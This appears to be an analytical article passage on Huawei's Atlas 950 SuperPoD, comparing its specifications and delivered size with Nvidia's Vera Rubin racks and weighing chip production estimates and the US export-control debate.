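Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* calls Huawei's method "brute force" and cautions that real programs may not reach the peak figures. Huawei's defenders can raise the same caution about the rack comparison, which counts only peak computing power. Seven Nvidia racks match the announced SuperPoD in FP8, but it would take 24 to match its HBM bandwidth, 57 to match its HBM capacity and 76 to match its interconnect. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so 24 racks is a fairer comparison for that work than seven. Those 24 racks would need about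 4.3 MW, a third of Huawei's ceiling. The 57 racks would need about 10 MW, so Nvidia's power advantage is much smaller for a buyer who mainly needs memory capacity.

Nvidia has the advantage in software. Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN, the software layer for programming Ascend chips, far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. Software can greatly affect performance even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one Nvidia rack generated 1,920 tokens per second per package with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, at about the same speed for each user.

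Both companies have published results for their new machines. CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production NVL72 and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as on Nvidia's previous generation. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that the results used for the previous generation were from 2025. Compared with July 2026 results for the GB300, the latest rack of that generation, the new rack produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and four times as many at around 200.

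智东西 reports that Huawei's 1,024-chip product has 1.5 to 1.7 times the training efficiency and two to three times the inference performance of other systems, but does not name those systems. In a more specific test, the time to exchange 1 KB messages between experts fell from 70 to 8.6 microseconds. This supports Huawei's claims about delay but does not show how many tokens the machine generates.

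As of early December 2026, no public benchmark appears to have run the same model on an Atlas 950 SuperPoD and a Vera Rubin NVL72. SemiAnalysis has come closest. Its *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks the speed of DeepSeek V4 on Nvidia and AMD hardware and analyses a trace (a record of a chip's operations as it runs a model) from an Ascend 950DT. In October, SemiAnalysis published microbenchmarks of the 950PR, which time individual operations. These can show how well a single chip performs, but not how well thousands of chips work together.

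## What was delivered, and how many can be made

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD reached the market slightly ahead of schedule, but at an eighth of its announced size. Huawei (2026) still advertised up to 8,192 NPUs when it presented the machine in Barcelona on 1 March 2026. Yicai Global reported that on 13 July the company's website described a 1,024-card machine. On 17 July, Huawei showed 16 compute racks with 1,024 NPUs at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. By 17 September, the first Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use. That month, 董 and 白 (2026) gave 1,024 NPUs as this generation's maximum in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Huawei's product page lists two sizes, 64 and 1,024 NPUs.

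凤凰网科技 in July, 陶 in August and ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) in October still gave the older figure of 8,192 chips as the upper limit, alongside performance figures for the 1,024-chip machine. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an installed 8,192-chip machine, and Huawei does not appear to have publicly explained the smaller size.

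### The product against the plan

The table shows Huawei's published figures for one compute rack, multiplied by 16. The last column gives Nvidia's figures for one Vera Rubin rack, including the HBM bandwidth and interconnect figures from before Nvidia lowered them.

| Measure | Announced, 8,192 NPUs | On sale, 1,024 NPUs | Share of the plan | One Nvidia rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 computing power | 8.2 EFLOPS | 0.94 EFLOPS | 11% | 1.26 EFLOPS |
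| FP4 computing power | 16.4 EFLOPS | 1.83 EFLOPS | 11% | 2.52 EFLOPS (dense) |
| HBM | 1,180 TB | 98 TB | 8% | 20.7 TB |
| HBM bandwidth | 32.8 PB/s | 4.1 PB/s | 13% | 1.6 PB/s |
| Scale-up interconnect | 16.4 PB/s | 1.72 PB/s | 10% | 0.26 PB/s |

Huawei rounds the FP8 figure up to 1 EFLOPS, which is still below the 1.2 EFLOPS that Xu's ratio of 6.7 implied for a single NVL144. Sixteen Huawei racks therefore now have less computing power than the one Nvidia rack he compared them with, though they still have nearly five times its HBM and more than six times its interconnect bandwidth.

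HBM capacity has shrunk more than anything else because each chip has less of it. Xu announced 144 GB per Ascend 950DT, but the SuperPoD on sale uses a version with 96 GB and the same 4 TB per second of bandwidth. The chips in the Atlas 650E, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, also have 96 GB but are slower. Huawei lists 6.43 PFLOPS in FP8 for the server, or 0.80 per chip, compared with 0.92 in the SuperPoD.

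Huawei may be sorting its chips by quality. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the compute dies and HBM stacks meet the target specification. Huawei therefore sells many variants of the 950 and pairs weaker memory with weaker compute dies, whereas Nvidia sorts only the compute dies. The limits of air cooling could also explain the slower chips in the Atlas 650E.

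Another much-quoted figure, 256 TB, is the size of the address space (the range of addresses that a processor can use), not the amount of installed memory. ChinaTechNews calls it a "unified memory space", and TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) calls it "globally addressable memory". Yicai Global correctly describes it as virtual. It equals 2<sup>48</sup> bytes, the range of a 48-bit address. The installed amount depends on the buyer. Each rack has up to 192 slots for ordinary 64 GB memory modules, so 16 full racks would add 197 TB to the 98 TB of HBM, making the total slightly larger than the address space.

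Besides the 3-microsecond round trip, ChinaTechNews reports a single-hop delay of 200 nanoseconds, down from 2 microseconds with older protocols. The single-hop figure covers only one step through the network, so it does not show whether the product meets Xu's target of 2.1 microseconds.

### The successor is also smaller than planned

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Atlas 950's successor, the 15,488-chip Atlas 960 SuperPoD, for late 2027. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, still described a machine of that size, in 220 racks, on the day Huawei presented the new generation in September 2026. But the Atlas 960E that Huawei launched has at most 4,096 chips, about a quarter of the planned number.

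It would match the performance Xu had promised for the Atlas 950, 8 EFLOPS in FP8 and 16 EFLOPS in FP4, with half as many chips. TechNode gives its HBM capacity as 1 PB, also close to the original plan for the Atlas 950. Huawei says the new Ascend 960 chip is three quarters ahead of schedule and will be ready in the first quarter of 2027. An air-cooled SuperPoD should follow in the second quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the third, according to *华为昇腾超节点已部署1000多套 下一代昇腾960提前亮相* (王, 2026). If Huawei keeps to these dates, the performance it announced for late 2026 will arrive about three quarters late.

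The main change in the design is the use of near-packaged optics (NPO), which convert electrical signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. This shortens the electrical path and saves power. Huawei (2026) says that 5,500 of its NPO units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules, cut power use by more than 550 kW and double the time the system runs without a fault.

These figures suggest one reason the Atlas 950 stopped at 1,024 chips. With conventional modules, the new machine would need about 12 per NPU, three times as many as the Atlas 950 on sale uses. Its chips may each need more bandwidth, but larger networks also need more optical links, and each link can fail. The network's layout may be another reason. In the UB-Mesh design, 1,024 NPUs form one pod, and a larger machine needs another layer of switches.

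### Customers and installations

王 reports that more than 370 customers use Huawei's SuperPoDs, but according to TechNode, the 1,000 or more machines installed by September were the older Ascend 910C type. Huawei says the Ascend 950 version is in commercial use, but it did not give the number of units in its September announcements.

Huawei also rents out the machine through a cloud service, which offers a 1,024-chip cluster and opened to customers in China on 30 September and overseas on 30 November. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei designed the service to sustain a training run for 40 days and to recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Huawei also promises 20% more tokens than its previous generation of infrastructure delivered, much less than the 26.5-fold increase in inference throughput that Xu announced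 for the full machine. The two figures may not be comparable, since the 20% gain comes from improvements in scheduling, caching and algorithms, while the 26.5-fold increase covers a whole SuperPoD.

Two other known installations are in Shanghai and Shantou. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that Huawei and the local branch of China Telecom started a liquid-cooled cluster in Shanghai in September, with room for up to 1,024 chips. The Shantou cluster, on the southern coast, opened in November for foreign customers. It stands beside a landing station for undersea cables, which can bring in data from abroad and send back the model's answers. Chinese companies call this business "token export". The project cost 1 billion yuan, or $150 million. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT. At that price, the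 entire budget would buy 7,500 chips, fewer than the 8,192 in one SuperPoD of the announced size.

The best evidence of heavy use comes from DeepSeek, which runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware for a substantial part of its live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). During two hours of operation, the average request contained about 98,000 input tokens. Half of the users waited less than 277 milliseconds for the first token, and each then received about 138 tokens per second.

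Caching explains much of the short wait. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that the system had already cached results for 97.2% of the input, so it processed only about 2,750 new tokens per request. The article also names the hardware as "950DT-PC16 UBL128", which suggests a group of 128 chips, or two racks. DeepSeek's figures show that the chips can serve a commercial model at good speed, but they are not a test of a 1,024-chip machine or the full 8,192-chip design.

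DeepSeek estimates that it earns about 118 yuan in revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices. A chip earning this around the clock would bring in $20,000 in about seven weeks, before electricity and other costs. This may explain why demand is strong even though Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, as The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported from Bloomberg. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, although it and other leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware.

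### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei told customers that prices rose because components were in tight supply. HBM is the scarcest. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million compute dies that year but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory. The Council on Foreign Relations cites this estimate and two others for 2025: 200,000 chips for all of China, from the US Department of Commerce, and 300,000 to 400,000, from people familiar with Huawei's plans.

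Later estimates are much higher. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations had used as a deliberately extreme assumption. Much of the difference may come from foreign parts. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before US export controls on it took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

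Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, which matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Only about 320,000 are 950DTs, the type in the SuperPoD. Another 750,000 are 950PRs, which use cheaper memory than HBM, and 430,000 are older 910Cs. The memory stockpile does not help with the 950DT because it is mostly older 16 GB stacks, while a 96 GB chip needs four faster 24 GB stacks.

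Epoch AI estimates that 240,000 of the 950DTs depend on Chinese memory. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that a chip is finished five months after work on its wafer starts, and that Huawei receives 75% of CXMT's output and all of the much smaller output of a second maker, XMC.

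The other 80,000 chips would use smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates the amount by converting the unusually high revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, who allegedly smuggle HBM, into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls this estimate highly speculative. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a broker in Shenzhen said one unit of HBM3E, a recent type, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the distributors' prices rose similarly, their revenue would represent much less memory than Epoch AI assumes.

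The same report says Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, and has told some that its next chip, the 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China. This would contradict the idea that Huawei controls its own supply chain, but the evidence is thin. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both memory makers say they comply with the rules.

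Manufacturing yield, the share of dies that work, is a second limit, and Huawei does not publish it. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by assuming a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If defects are spread evenly over the silicon, a die of area *A* has a yield of 0.7 to the power of *A*/137. The 665-square-millimetre dies of the Ascend 910C would then have a yield of about 18%, and the 400-square-millimetre dies of the 950 about 35%. Huawei can sell some imperfect dies in its weaker variants, so the share it can use is probably higher.

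Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, updated in November 2026, gives an idea of the pace of installation. It estimates the site's power and computing capacity from company disclosures and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI concludes that Horinger holds the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, all of it in older Ascend models. A new building for Ascend 950s should open in early 2028. It has room for a reported 100,000 chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to install about 76,000, based on how full other data centres in the area are.

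Others emphasize Huawei's progress more than its current production volume. Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that the company is closing the gap through new chip architectures. Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan also sees the "effective gap" narrowing because of better packaging, optical networks and software. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software ecosystem already mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will have nearly 80% of China's market for AI server chips in 2026 (李, 2026, *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*). None of these views directly contradicts the production estimates, since a company can dominate its home market and still fall far short of demand.

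### How many machines a year's output would fill

The next table divides several estimates of 2026 chip output by the size of each machine. The last column shows the share of the year's chips that one Atlas 950 SuperCluster would need at its planned size of 524,288 NPUs. The Council on Foreign Relations' two scenarios, from December 2025, do not separate the 950DT from the 950PR, so they overstate the number of chips available for the SuperPoD.

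| Estimate of 2026 output | Chips | 1,024-chip machines | 8,192-chip machines | Share for one SuperCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 950DT with Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 234 | 29 | 218% |
| Epoch AI, all 950DT | 320,000 | 312 | 39 | 164% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, median, all 950 | 500,000 | 488 | 61 | 105% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, high, all 950 | 1,000,000 | 976 | 122 | 52% |

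By Epoch AI's estimate, a single SuperCluster would use about 20 months of 950DT production at the 2026 rate. DeepSeek's planned purchase equals half of the 2026 output. If each chip had the announced 144 GB of memory instead of 96 GB, the HBM for 320,000 chips would be enough for only 213,000, or 26 full-size SuperPoDs.

The chip shortage is a strong reason to doubt the SuperCluster, but it doesn't explain the missing 8,192-chip SuperPoD as well. One SuperPoD would need less than 3% of the estimated output of 950DTs, so Huawei could probably have built one for a large customer or as a demonstration. It may have preferred to spread scarce chips over more buyers, or the larger network may not have been ready.

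Huawei still aims to build clusters of this size. It says a cluster of Atlas 960E machines can connect up to 512,000 NPUs, or a million with a different network layout. The Straits Times mentions a nearer goal of 100,000 linked chips, which would use just under a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

### What the two sides conclude about export controls

The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the controls work and should remain. In its high scenario, Huawei makes enough chips for about 600 full-size SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 rack-scale systems. A SuperPoD is much larger than a rack, but even if each one matches six or seven Nvidia racks in FP8 performance, Huawei's total is little more than 1% of Nvidia's.

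Epoch AI reaches a similar view with newer data. It estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips together have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's, with an uncertainty range that extends up to 6%. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would stay near 1% of Nvidia's total through 2028. Even if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects faster growth by 2030, when Chinese memory production could be many times larger.

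The opposing argument is that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025 partly because it feared Huawei was becoming a viable rival, which would make the controls less effective. ServerNews has since reported new restrictions, including on the H200. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese internet company Tencent, said a new ban on Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips will hurt the country's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

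Epoch AI describes how export controls could help Huawei improve its software. Companies that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a reason to adapt their models to Huawei's Ascend chips, and their work exposes software faults that Huawei can then fix. DeepSeek's released code for Ascend chips fits this pattern. The disagreement over the controls is therefore largely about timing. The production figures support the claim that the controls limit China's computing power now, while the case against the controls depends on how much Huawei's products improve because Chinese customers have to use them.
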